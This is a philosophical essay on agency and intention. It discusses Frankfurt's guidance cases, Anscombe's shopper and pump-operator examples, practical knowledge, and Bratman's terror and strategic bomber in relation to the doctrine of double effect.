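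Luca Ferrero, in *Action*, treats it as uncontroversial that an action originates in an agent who has some privileged, direct and immediate, though possibly not exclusive, control. The lone driver has that control over the car, the learner has it in the lesson, and Jones has it over his own hand. But if control needn't be exclusive, the instructor may share it. We would blame him if he just watched while the learner hit a cyclist. It would be odd to say he was doing nothing during the lesson, and perhaps just as odd to say this of Black.

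### Frankfurt against Frankfurt

Di Nucci reaches a similar conclusion in a footnote. He says that if guidance is what makes something an action, Black seems to take part even when he doesn't intervene, because he keeps the capacity to correct or inhibit what Jones does. Jones and Black would then be acting together. This is a problem for Frankfurt, whose 1969 argument depends on our ignoring Black while he is idle. A defender of guidance could answer that Black's readiness is like Pettit's posts beside the rolling ball, which make the ball's course resilient but don't set it moving. But the same is true of the driver's readiness, since gravity moves the car. To count the driver as acting but not Black, Frankfurt would have to add a condition, such as that nobody else is already guiding the movement.

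Di Nucci's main argument is about what would happen if Black did intervene. Frankfurt imagined Black manipulating Jones's brain and nerves directly enough to determine what Jones chose and did. Jones would then be unable to adjust, regulate or stop his own movements, so on the guidance view he would not be acting. His movements would cause Smith's death, but if anyone killed Smith it would be Black, just as a policeman, not his baton, is the one who hits someone. Frankfurt claimed that Jones couldn't have avoided killing Smith because he would have killed him with or without Black's intervention. That reason fails if Jones doesn't kill Smith when Black intervenes.

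Di Nucci considers the objection that Black could intervene more gently, by grabbing the wheel just long enough to steer Jones onto the right exit and then letting him drive the rest of the way. He replies that Jones was about to decide against the killing, so Jones would turn back as soon as he had the wheel again. To guarantee the result, Black would have to keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over. This reply is persuasive if Black changes only Jones's course, but less so if Black gives him an irresistible desire to see Smith dead. Jones would then not want to turn back, and he could aim, miss and aim again without help.

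Even if Jones doesn't kill Smith in the case where Black intervenes, it doesn't follow that he avoids killing him. Di Nucci thinks it does count towards avoiding it, since Jones wasn't going to kill Smith and didn't. But in another paper, defending Frankfurt's example, Di Nucci argues that Jones doesn't avoid the killing, because it isn't up to him whether Black intervenes. This second view seems more natural. If a bus knocks a man down on his way to refuse a bribe, he has neither taken the bribe nor refused it. So Frankfurt might be able to maintain the positions in both his papers, but he would have to give up the claim that Jones kills Smith either way.

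The two papers conflict less over what Jones actually does. Frankfurt defined guidance as a readiness to keep behaviour on course, and Black leaves Jones with that readiness. If Smith ducked, Jones could take aim again. Black would step in only to stop Jones from giving up. Mele's demon is a more serious obstacle, because it would prevent the driver even from correcting a drift towards the ditch.

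Di Nucci's argument also changes which outcome Black can have a fallback policy for. If Jones no longer acts once Black takes over his brain, Black can't use that method to make Jones kill Smith, so the real value of q is 0, whatever Black believes. His policy would restore only a different outcome, Smith's death through the movements of Jones's body. Black would not have this problem if he relied on threats, since a man who shoots under threat is still acting. To say which outcome a fallback policy is for, we therefore need to know what the intervention would bring about, as well as when it would occur.

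### Watching for the wrong move or predicting it

Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes two ways Black might operate. A conditional intervener responds when Jones begins to do or choose the wrong thing. A counterfactual intervener responds to an earlier sign, such as a blush or a twitch, and steps in before Jones begins to choose. Vihvelin classes Frankfurt's original Black as a counterfactual intervener. She finds a much older case of conditional intervention in John Locke's story of a man who wakes in a locked room and is happy to stay there. The door would stop him from leaving, but he is still free to try.

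Kittle (2014), in *Vihvelin and Fischer on ‘pre-decisional’ intervention*, objects to these labels because both kinds of intervener exist and only their interventions are hypothetical. He prefers "post-decisional" for intervention that follows Jones's choice and "pre-decisional" for intervention that forestalls it. The coasting driver resembles a conditional intervener, since he corrects the car when it starts to drift. He could also brake early if he sees ice on the next bend, but he has to stay at the wheel to deal with whatever he failed to predict.

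A perfect predictor doesn't have to be present when the outcome occurs. Vihvelin imagines that she always bets on heads and has a friend, again called Black, who knows each morning how that evening's coin toss will land. If it will be tails, he tampers with the coin or the table. He finishes by noon and may be asleep during the toss. When he foresaw heads and left everything alone, the coin still had a 50% chance of landing tails, so Vihvelin says she won fairly. She concludes that if Black foresees that Jones will make the right choice and leaves him alone, he hasn't taken away Jones's ability to choose otherwise.

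The sleeping Black is a problem for the idea that Black always takes part. Guidance in Frankfurt's sense happens during the movement, and a man who made his check at dawn and went to bed is not ready to correct anything in the evening. Di Nucci's footnote can apply to a Black who stays beside Jones with his finger on the button, but not to one who is asleep. Yet both have a fallback policy for the same outcome, and it is equally good evidence that they want it, so whether someone wants a result is a separate question from whether he is now guiding the process that leads to it.

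Vihvelin's claim about abilities is more controversial. John Martin Fischer replied that the coin could have landed tails only because Black had left, whereas Frankfurt's Black stays. Kittle doesn't think this difference matters, since a perfect predictor could check and intervene as early as he liked. But Kittle agrees with Fischer that Jones couldn't have refrained, and he thinks the coin couldn't have landed tails either.

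Cohen, in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, gives an example in which an intervener who never acts affects what an agent can do. Julie is standing on a cliff, and an injured camper is on another cliff across a gap too wide to jump. She knows that Black, hundreds of miles away, will make a bridge appear if a sign in her brain shows that she is about to step towards the camper. She walks off to a concert instead. Cohen says that she was able to help, partly because of what Black would have done. He argues that if Black can give Julie an ability without acting, then a Black who would remove an existing bridge can also take an ability away without acting. Levy similarly concludes in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* that interventions that never happen can affect what capacities an agent has.

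This doesn't show that Black acts while he waits. The contented man in Locke's story can't get out because of the lock, but nobody thinks the lock does anything while he sits there. Black's policy can similarly limit Jones's options without making the killing something Black did.

### What Black intends while he waits

Black has at least a conditional intention to make Jones kill Smith if Jones is about to decide against it. Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, describes such an intention as a commitment to a contingency plan. The agent has settled what to do if he learns that some condition holds. The condition affects his interests, and he doesn't yet know whether it holds but can find out without undue effort. Black fits this description well, since he cares what Jones decides and can find out just by watching Jones's face.

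Ferrero thinks the condition is part of what the agent commits to doing. Someone who says "I will do A if C" commits to doing A-in-condition-C, so the condition limits what counts as success. On this account, Black would not be carrying out his intention if he lost patience and took control of Jones when Jones was about to shoot anyway. If Jones shoots unprompted, Black gets what he wanted without carrying out his conditional intention.

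Black's conditional intention doesn't imply that he intends, without any condition, that Jones will kill Smith. Ludwig, in a reply to Ferrero, argues that we should not read the reasons for an intention into its content. Suppose Black hires a technician to press the button if Jones's face shows that he will refuse. The technician has the same conditional intention as Black would have in his place, but he may be there only for the wages and not care whether Smith lives. We might still want to say that Black has the wider intention, because he has settled the matter and can count on Smith's death in his other plans.

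An onlooker could tell them apart by what happens if the device breaks. Black would repair it before Jones made up his mind, or look for some other way to force him. The technician, whose orders are only to press the button, could press it, find that nothing happened and go home. The trouble an agent takes to keep himself ready is therefore better evidence of the wider intention than his readiness alone. (It isn't conclusive, since a conscientious technician might also mend the device.)

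The driver's conditional intentions differ from Black's because many of them are exceptions to what he is doing. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, observes that when we say we intend to do something, we rarely mean that we will do it no matter what. Klass gives the example of someone who intends to go to a meeting unless the organisers cancel it or something more important comes up. Similarly, a driver who intends to coast to the bottom will normally stop if a child runs into the road. When he brakes, he gives up coasting for the sake of something else, whereas Black would intervene to bring about the killing he wants.

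### What the driver wants

Frankfurt tells us what Black wants, but he says only that the driver might be satisfied with the car's speed and direction. Suppose a lorry pulls out and the driver brakes just in time. He plainly has a fallback policy for not crashing, and we can reasonably infer that he wants not to crash. We have much less reason to infer that he wants to reach the bottom of the hill, because a driver who didn't mind where he ended up would brake just as readily.

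We would learn more about what the driver wants if the car rolled to a halt on a level stretch halfway down. A driver who wanted to reach the bottom would start the engine. One who simply enjoyed coasting might go back up for another run, and one who had stopped caring about either might get out and look at the view. All three would have braked for the lorry. They would also all steer around a pothole, since the first needs an undamaged car to reach the bottom and the other two want one anyway.

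So Frankfurt can be right that the driver guides the car all the way down even if he never had the goal of arriving there. Di Nucci goes further and says that someone could have complete control over a movement with no motivation to perform it. That may be too strong for the ordinary driver, who presumably has some reason for letting the car roll, but we can't tell what the reason is from his readiness to intervene. Carter's suicidal driver braked because he wanted his family to live, but an onlooker who saw only the car stopping short of the cliff could easily conclude that he wanted to live himself.

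## Anscombe's shopper and pump operator

In section 32 of *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up the same, but they differ in what needs correcting when one doesn't match what he bought. If the shopper's wife points out that butter is on the list and he has bought margarine, he will go back for butter rather than change the word on the list to "margarine". But if the detective has written "butter", he should cross it out, because the mistake is in his record.

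Anscombe called the shopper's error a mistake in performance rather than in judgment, a phrase she took from the *Magna Moralia*, an ancient work traditionally attributed to Aristotle. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that philosophers now call the difference between the two lists one of "direction of fit". The basket is supposed to match the shopper's list, whereas the detective's list is supposed to match what is in the basket.

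We can find the direction of fit by asking which the man would change if the list and the basket didn't match. A morning without errors doesn't answer this, just as a knot that holds doesn't show whether the mother cares about it. The answer depends on how each man uses his piece of paper, not on the words written on it. A detective who slipped butter into the basket to avoid correcting his record would be using that record as a shopping list.

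However, a mistake in performance is still a mistake even if nobody corrects it. A shopper who keeps the margarine because the shop is a mile away has still bought the wrong thing. People also change lists that were never records. Anscombe noted that someone who sets out in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on his list will come home without it, and nobody will say that he shopped badly. He may cross the tackle out, as may someone who no longer wants the butter on his list. Both change the list to match the basket, as the detective would, although the list expressed an intention. So whether someone would correct the list or the basket is good evidence of the direction of fit, but it isn't the same thing as the direction of fit.

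The direction of fit also doesn't show who decided that the man should buy butter. Anscombe noted that the list has the same relation to the purchases whether he wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him, though in the second case it works as an order. A husband who detests butter may still go back to the shop for it because it is on his wife's list, so we can infer from his return that he intends to buy butter, but hardly that he wants any himself.

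### The question "Why?"

The obvious way to learn more is to ask him why he is buying it. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others. If someone announces what the cafeteria is serving, "Why?" may be a request for evidence, such as a sign on the door. If the lights go out, it is a request for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, it is a request for his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee. Only this last sense is Anscombe's, and it doesn't apply if the man didn't know he was doing what he did, or if the movement was involuntary. It still applies if he answers "for no particular reason", since he then accepts that he could have had one.

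Anscombe holds that a person knows without observation what he is intentionally doing. A man can usually say that his knee is bent without looking down or relying on a tingle in it. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces this idea to Wittgenstein's remarks about the position of one's limbs, which Anscombe extended to intentions. I have to look at the blackboard to know what someone else is writing, but not to know what I am writing. This knowledge covers only some descriptions of what a person does. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, points out that someone raising her arm knows she is raising it, but not which muscles are contracting.

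Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. The people who live there control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. Someone has put a slow poison in the source of the water. He has told the man at the pump about the poison and said he hopes better people will take power once the residents are dead. As the man's arm goes up and down, it casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. If we ask why he is beating out that rhythm, he may reply that he didn't know he was. But if we ask why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is operating the pump. He is doing that to replenish the water supply, and he is replenishing the supply to poison the people in the house.

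Anscombe labelled these descriptions A to D and held that they all describe one action. Each description after the first gives an intention with which the man does what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention with which he does all the rest. If we ask why he is poisoning these people, he may say that he wants a better government. He is already pumping, but he isn't yet bringing about a better government, so his answer gives a further intention without redescribing what he is doing now. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the man's own reasoning would run in the opposite order, from the end he wants back to the movement of his arm.

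The repair question can show how far along the series a man's aims extend. If his arm gets tired, he will switch to the other one whether he wants only to fill the cistern or also to kill the household. If the handle snaps, he will probably fetch a bucket in either case. But if the household starts drinking bottled water, only the man who wants to kill them has something to repair, and he has to find another way to do it.

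Anscombe's own condition for acting in order to achieve something is closer to the removal question. A man who accepts that Q won't happen if he does P can't be doing P in order that Q. Suppose he says he is going upstairs to get his camera, and someone tells him it is in the cellar. He can dispute this or turn round. If he agrees but says he is still going upstairs to get it, we no longer understand him.

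### "I was only doing my usual job"

Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he doesn't care about it and is only doing his usual job. Anscombe accepted that, if this is true, he isn't poisoning the household intentionally. He replenishes the supply intentionally, and the poisoning is a side effect he knows about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention says instead that someone who is paid to pump, and carries on after learning of the poison, poisons the inhabitants intentionally even though he doesn't intend them any harm. On that view, a person can do something intentionally without being at all disposed to make sure it happens.

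Rachael Wiseman argues that Anscombe's book came out of ethical and political disputes, including her public opposition to Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. So it mattered to Anscombe how much of what he knowingly does a man can disown. She thought it absurd that the pump operator could settle this by making a little speech to himself, saying that he intended only to earn a living and not to poison anyone. But she also had to explain how anyone could check the same answer when it was sincere.

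She replied that we can check it up to a point. If the man says he was doing his usual job, it has to be his usual job. He also mustn't do anything outside that job that helps the poisoning, unless he can credibly explain why. Suppose one of the inhabitants is about to notice something odd about the water source, and the man calls him away. The man then needs a reason other than keeping the inhabitant from noticing, and he becomes harder to believe with each incident of this kind.

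The man calls the inhabitant away, as someone with a fallback policy for the poisoning would. Anscombe in effect used the fallback test as evidence against what a man says about himself. She also saw that the test could mislead, because he might only have wanted to avoid the enormous trouble that a discovery would cause him. The bottled water would help here too, since a man who wanted the family dead would have a reason to do something about the water, while one who wanted to avoid trouble would have every reason to leave things as they were.

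Anscombe thought the case would be different if pumping weren't the man's usual job and the poisoner had hired him to do it. Even if he cared only about the money, he would be earning it by pumping poisoned water, and a man can't deny intending what he does as a means to his end. He would have a better defence if he had tried to cheat the poisoner, for example by adding what he believed was an antidote.

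She thought these checks can't settle every case, and that in some we have only the man's word. One man may not care whether the household dies, while another is very glad to learn that he will help to kill them just by carrying on with his job. The two may act and look the same, each simply grunting when he hears about the poison. Yet if the second man would truthfully say that he pumped to help finish them off, then by Anscombe's criterion he poisoned them intentionally. This could be so even if he would do nothing to save the plan from failing, since a man can be glad to help with a murder when it takes no effort but unwilling to go to any trouble over it. A "no" to the repair question is therefore weak evidence against an intention when the agent cares only a little about the outcome.

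### A readiness that nobody has seen

Now suppose the household installs an electric pump and keeps the man on to work the old handle if the pump stops. The pump never stops, so although he has a fallback policy for keeping the cistern full, nobody has seen him carry it out.

Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She was distinguishing wanting from wishing and hoping, and held that someone who does nothing towards getting a thing doesn't want it in the sense that interested her. By this standard, the man beside the electric pump can still want the cistern full. If he watches the gauge and greases the handle, he is already doing something towards it, and if we ask why, he can say that he is keeping the house supplied with water. A point of Kevin Falvey's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, also helps. A person can be doing something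 in a broad sense when nothing she is doing at that moment is for the sake of it, as someone is still writing a letter while she takes a break to cook a snack.

An action is harder to find if the man is at home in bed, having agreed to come if the telephone rings. Anscombe didn't deny that he might have an intention. In a passage that Speaks quotes, she allowed that a man's intention can be complete even if he does nothing to carry it out. But she objected to concluding from this that we must look only into his mind and consider what he actually does last. She wanted to consider it first. She also denied that an action is intentional because of any extra feature that exists when the agent performs it. An inner declaration, for instance, doesn't make an action intentional, because a man can tell himself "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke.

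Speaks objects, much as Okasha did to Nagel, that this confuses how we detect a thing with what it depends on. Electrons don't depend on the blips by which physicists detect them. If intentions are like electrons, the sleeping man's intention could be perfectly real although no repair had ever revealed it. Speaks thinks it more charitable to read Anscombe as making a claim about the order of explanation: we need an account of intentional action before we can explain intentions for the future. (Michael Bratman started from the other end, with intentions for the future.)

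Anscombe didn't think an intention was just a prediction of what one would do, either. The man in bed might say, "If the pump stops, I'll come and work the handle." He might also say, "If the pump stops, I'll lose my temper." Both could accurately describe how he is disposed to behave. But he would support the second with evidence, such as what happened when his boiler broke down. He would support the first with a reason for doing it, such as that the family needs water, and this marks it as an expression of intention.

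A person can even intend to do something he predicts he won't do. Anscombe's example was a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, and yet is determined not to. The man in bed may know that he sleeps through telephone calls and still intend to come, in which case he has the intention without the fallback policy.

Some of Anscombe's followers, such as Michael Thompson, hold that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some intentions don't fit this description, such as the intention to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is hard to say what action that person, or the man in bed, is now on the way to performing. Anscombe would have had less difficulty with the man in bed, since she thought that "Why?" also applies to statements about the future. She would probably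 have accepted his answer if it was credible. But we could check it against little except whether he lives near enough to come, keeps the telephone by his bed and has left the handle in working order. We would be relying mostly on what he told us, when the fallback test was supposed to let us rely on what he did.

Anscombe thought that animals can have intentions even though they can't answer questions. She observed that we naturally explain a cat's crouching and slinking by saying that it is stalking a bird, although the cat can't express any intention. Here we are explaining something the cat is already doing. A cat asleep on a mat isn't doing anything we could describe in the same way, even if it would stalk a bird that landed nearby.

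### Knowing what one is doing and putting it right

Anscombe followed Aquinas in calling a person's practical knowledge of what he is doing "the cause of what it understands". John Schwenkler, in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, traces this idea back through Aquinas to Aristotle. The detective's knowledge that there is margarine in the basket is, by contrast, speculative, meaning that it comes from the margarine's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that practical knowledge is at least the formal cause of an action. The agent's understanding of what he is doing makes it an action of that kind and sets the standard for doing it properly. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe also thought it was an efficient cause, one that helps produce the movement.

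Anscombe's simplest example of a failure to meet this standard is someone who says to himself, "Now I press Button A", and presses Button B. She said that the mistake is in what he did, not in what he said. Newstead reports that many philosophers reject this, because they think all knowledge has the same direction of fit and is true only if the world is as it represents. On their view, the sentence about Button A is false, however good a standard it sets. Newstead defends Anscombe's claim that we know what we are doing without observation, but doesn't try to defend her on this point.

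If practical knowledge sets a standard for the action, correcting one's errors might be part of having it. Schwenkler, in *Doing and Knowing*, holds that an action is intentional because the agent guides or controls it in virtue of knowing what she is doing. On this view, a bricklayer who straightens a crooked row does so in virtue of knowing that she is building a wall. This helps with a counterexample that Speaks raises against Anscombe's definition. A dizzy man may know without observation both that he is falling and that he is falling because he is dizzy, yet he isn't falling intentionally. He doesn't use this knowledge to guide the fall, in Frankfurt's sense or any other, and he would grab a banister if he could.

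But one of Anscombe's own examples suggests that a person can have practical knowledge with no chance to correct anything. She imagined a man who directs the construction of a building he can't see, purely by giving orders and without receiving any reports. She held that he has practical knowledge of what the builders are doing, yet if a wall goes up crooked, he will never find out. A defender of Schwenkler could say that the man would send new orders if he did receive a report, and that this disposition is enough. That may be right, but he would then learn something new from the report, and he would need it as well as his practical knowledge to make the correction.

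Newstead gives a further reason for keeping the two apart. Feedback from a person's muscles takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, but a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts. She can't correct a badly formed letter until she has begun to form it. Speaks also questions the order of explanation. It seems more natural to say that I know I am walking to the refrigerator because I am doing it intentionally than the other way round.

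It is also unclear what the director knows if the builders ignore him. Anscombe raised this problem herself and answered it with the phrase about mistakes in performance. Many readers have concluded that practical knowledge is in some sense independent of what happens. Özaltun argues that this is a misreading and that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens. On that view, it would be hard to say that the director knows about a house nobody has built. Ometto and Miltenburg (2024), in *The factivity of practical knowledge*, describe mistakes in performance as a threat to any account on which intentional action essentially involves knowing what one is doing.

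I think a single correction is better seen as evidence of practical knowledge than as part of it, but a general tendency to do what one thinks one is doing may well be part of it. In a passage Newstead quotes, Anscombe said that what a man does, under its more immediate descriptions, must only rarely differ from what he thinks he is doing. A shopper can keep the margarine today and still have intended to buy butter. But if he came home with the wrong things every week and never minded, we would start to doubt that his list expressed an intention.

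### The carbon copier

Anscombe's account also has difficulty with people who doubt that they are succeeding. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) quotes her as saying that without practical knowledge, what happens isn't the execution of an intention. Davidson disagreed. He imagined a man writing heavily on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If the man is in fact making ten copies, Davidson said, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

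The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply that several philosophers have drawn from Thompson's work. Someone can be crossing the road even if a car hits him before he reaches the other side, so he can know that he is crossing without knowing that he will get across. Similarly, the copier can know that he is making ten copies before he knows that he will succeed. If only five sheets come out legible the first time, he can make five more. This reply depends on his having something very like a fallback policy for ten copies. Because he would make up the shortfall, a poor first attempt doesn't show that he was wrong about what he was doing.

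We can rule that out by supposing that he is in a copying competition with only one attempt. Defenders of Anscombe concede that he may not know he is making ten copies, but deny that he is making them intentionally, because success would be too much of an accident. This seems right if he would succeed one time in fifty, but it is less convincing if he would succeed four times in five, since ten legible copies would then hardly be an accident, even though he might still have reasonable doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reply contentious and cites Kirley among its critics.

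Schwenkler used the pump example again for a case that doesn't depend on luck in the performance. A man is filling one of several cisterns, knowing that some are broken but not which. The one he is pumping into happens to be sound. If three out of ten leak, he should be only 70% confident that he is filling it. Yet he is in full control of the pumping, and if he is doing it to poison the household, the question "Why?" seems to apply in Anscombe's sense. So he is filling the cistern intentionally, although the most he can say is that he thinks so. His belief is true, but he would have believed the same at a broken cistern, and many philosophers hold that a belief that could so easily have been false isn't knowledge.

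One response is to require less knowledge. Davidson thought that a person must know what he is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The copier, for example, knows that he is pressing on the page. Speaks recommends Kieran Setiya's similar principle that anyone who acts intentionally is doing something in the belief that he is doing it. But as Speaks observes, we can't use this principle to determine which descriptions of an action are intentional. A man who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar believes that he is turning on the light, so he satisfies the principle whether or not he means to alert anyone.

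In another response, Sarah Paul argues that we infer what we are doing from what we intend and from the fact that we usually carry out our intentions. The inference is so quick and automatic that we don't notice making it. This explains why the copier doesn't know whether he is marking the tenth sheet, since he knows that he intends to but can't rely on his hand to reach it. Her account is incompatible with Anscombe's claim that the knowledge is immediate.

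The copier's doubts affect what we can infer from his corrections. If he were sure that all ten sheets were legible, he would have no reason to look at them. Because he doubts it, he lifts the corner of the tenth sheet and goes over the words again if they are faint. His readiness to do so is good evidence that he wants ten copies, but he checks partly because he doesn't know that he is making them.

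## Two bomber pilots and the line between aims and side effects

The man who has agreed to work the pump handle if the telephone rings, and has gone to bed, is a hard case for Anscombe because he isn't yet doing anything. He is an ordinary case for Michael Bratman, who starts from intentions for the future in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and asks what they contribute to a person's later reasoning. Deliberation often ends in an intention, which then becomes a starting point for more deliberation. We can easily miss this if we look only at what people are doing now.

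Suppose a woman decides in March to visit her sister in June but hasn't decided how to travel or who will feed the cat. Her plan is partial, as most plans are, and she fills it in as June approaches. If the day comes and she still intends to go but has done nothing about a ticket, she violates what Bratman calls means-end coherence, the demand that someone who intends an end also settle on the means she thinks necessary, in time to use them. Her plans must also be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, so she can't agree to work that weekend or rely on a railway line that she knows is closed. She is also committed to the visit in the sense that she doesn't reopen the question every morning. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

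The demand for consistency helps explain why Bratman doesn't reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. The woman may also want to go to a festival that weekend, and believe that she could easily get there. She can rationally want to do both even if she knows that they clash, but she can't rationally intend to do both.

### The two pilots

Bratman applied this theory to two wartime pilots. Both want to help win the war by dropping bombs that weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, and knows that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried a lot about this, but has concluded that the benefit of destroying the factory outweighs the children's deaths.

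On the common-sense view, Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect. Bratman accepted this but did not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he added that he was mainly interested in the psychology behind the distinction, and less in the moral principle some people base on it.

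Bratman drew the distinction by three roles that an intention plays in planning; it would be of little use if it rested only on how each pilot preferred to describe himself. An intention gives the agent the problem of finding means to it, rules out incompatible options, and guides the agent's conduct. Bratman (2017) still described plans in these terms thirty years later in *Rational Planning Agency*.

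### When the children leave

Suppose both pilots target the same town, where the school and the factory are so close together that either raid would destroy both. Each raid is planned for Tuesday.

On Sunday, each pilot has to plan his attack. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, quotes Bratman's examples of the problems that Terror Bomber faces, such as what time of day to attack and what sorts of bombs to use. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when they will be in class. Strategic Bomber also has to choose a time and a bomb, but he bases those choices on the factory's roof and the machines under it. He knows that he will kill the children, but he doesn't need to work out how.

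On Monday, a commander suggests moving some troops, which would be useful elsewhere but would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber can't consistently order this move and still intend to kill the children there, so his intention counts against it. He may decide the move is worth more than the raid, but then he has changed his mind about the raid. Strategic Bomber can agree to the move without giving up anything he intends. If the move would instead lead the enemy to take the machines out of the factory, Strategic Bomber, rather than Terror Bomber, would object.

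On Tuesday, when both pilots are already in the air, they hear that the enemy has evacuated the school anyway and bused the children to another one thirty miles away. Terror Bomber tries to keep track of the children and takes his bombs there. Strategic Bomber carries on to the factory. If he had heard on the radio that the factory's machines were leaving by train, he would have gone after the train.

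Terror Bomber's detour shows that he has a fallback policy for the children's deaths. Before the message, p, the probability that they will die if he keeps to his course, is close to 1, and he leaves the course alone. After it, p is close to 0, but q, the probability that they will die if he follows them, might be 0.6, so he turns. For Strategic Bomber p falls just as far and q may be just as high, but he does nothing to restore the outcome. (Terror Bomber isn't idle before the message, since he is flying a plane. The policy concerns changes to his course.)

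### Why following the children isn't enough

So the guidance role includes a fallback policy, but Bratman required the other two roles as well. A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, but it has no further means to work out and no other plans that its pursuit of the target could constrain. Bratman also argued, using the case of a player of two linked video games, that a person can guide her conduct towards a result without intending it.

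The planning roles also help when the agent has no chance to repair anything. If Terror Bomber's radio is broken, he will bomb an empty school and fly home. From his flight alone, an onlooker couldn't tell him from a pilot who was aiming at the building. But on Sunday he chose an hour when the children would be in class, and on Monday he opposed the troop movement because it would have saved them. We have to know how each pilot uses the school's timetable, not just that he asked for it, because Strategic Bomber might ask for it too, to attack when the classrooms are empty.

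The objection on Monday also helps to rule out a mere habit of chasing buses, which would account only for the detour on Tuesday.

### Failure, removal and repair

Antony Duff's criterion is that an action at least partly fails if an intended effect doesn't occur, and it gives the same verdict on the pilots. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff applies it to the real case of a man called Barrett, who set off a bomb at the wall of a jail to help some Fenian friends escape. The blast killed twelve people in the neighbourhood, and a court convicted Barrett of murder because he must have known that the bomb was likely to kill. Duff argues that Barrett may have foreseen the deaths but didn't intend them. He would still have carried out his plan if nobody had died, but he would have failed if the wall had held.

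The removal question is what Terror Bomber would do if he knew in advance that the raid wouldn't kill the children. He would stay on the ground or choose another target. The repair question is what he would do if he learned this while he could still change the result. Duff's criterion applies even when he learns it too late to change the result. Once he has dropped his only bombs on an empty school, his raid has failed, whether or not he would try again.

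Duff's criterion therefore covers cases where the agent has no way to correct a failure. Charles Fried imagined someone who tries to shoot a person with a rusty gun because he can find no other weapon. The gun will probably not fire, and if it doesn't, he has failed to do what he intended, even though he may have no other way to continue. The criterion's disadvantage is that such a failure may not be visible. An empty school in ruins looks the same whichever pilot bombed it. To know whether the raid failed, we have to know what the pilot was trying to do, which is what we wanted to find out.

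His disappointment wouldn't show what he intended, because people can be disappointed about things they never intended. Pruss (2018), in *The pastoral problem of double effect reasoning*, describes a pilot called Alice who bombs an enemy headquarters. Next door is a corporation that has done enormous environmental damage, and she finds it hard not to jump for joy at the death of its chief executive. If he had survived, she would presumably have been sorry, but that wouldn't mean her raid had failed.

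Another of Duff's examples shows how an attempt to correct an outcome can reveal that an action failed. A man desperate to get out of London boards the first available plane, which is going to Manchester, a city he dislikes. If the plane lands at Luton instead, his action hasn't failed. It would have failed if he had boarded because the plane was going to Manchester, perhaps to hide there. We can expect a man who wanted to reach Manchester to look for a train north, while one who only wanted to leave London would walk out of the airport content.

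Even so, an agent may intend an effect and do nothing to correct its failure. Pruss (2020), in *The possibility test for intentions*, considers "stretch goals", which a person intends to achieve but can miss without the whole action failing. He suggests that an action that misses such a goal is successful but not fully successful. Suppose Strategic Bomber hopes to hit a railway yard as well as the factory. If he misses the yard, he may fly home rather than risk a second pass. Duff's criterion can count this as a partial failure, but an onlooker who saw only that he didn't turn back would be wrong to conclude that he had never aimed at the yard.

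### What to hold fixed

According to Tully's (2015) review of *Ethics Without Intention*, Di Nucci argues that the removal question can't separate means from side effects, because the agent values neither in itself. Terror Bomber doesn't value the children's deaths in themselves. He would be happy to bomb an empty school if the enemy would surrender just as quickly.

But this depends on what we hold fixed. If we imagine that the children survive and the enemy surrenders anyway, both pilots would still be willing to drop their bombs. If the children survive and events take their normal course from there, only Terror Bomber's plan fails, because he was relying on their deaths to produce the terror. Only the second version separates the pilots. The answer to the repair question also depends on what we hold fixed. If the enemy surrenders while Terror Bomber is chasing the buses, he will turn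 for home because he no longer has a reason to want the children dead. This doesn't show that he never intended their deaths.

Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber doesn't need anyone to die, even in the normal course of events, because the enemy will be demoralised as long as the victims look dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the pilot still needs some way of making them look dead, and he does it by killing them, not with holograms or mind-altering drugs. That seems right, and the repair question supports it, because a pilot with no holograms who hears that the children have left has to go after them.

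Delaney finds a case of Mark Johnston's more difficult. An enemy leader in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and he will surrender if he sees that they have. An attacker explodes nuclear weapons over small civilian targets to make him surrender. The deaths do nothing to persuade the leader, who sees only the explosions. If everyone had left the night before, the attacker would still drop the bombs and would have no reason to follow the people. The removal question, the repair question and Duff's criterion all imply that the attacker doesn't intend to kill anyone.

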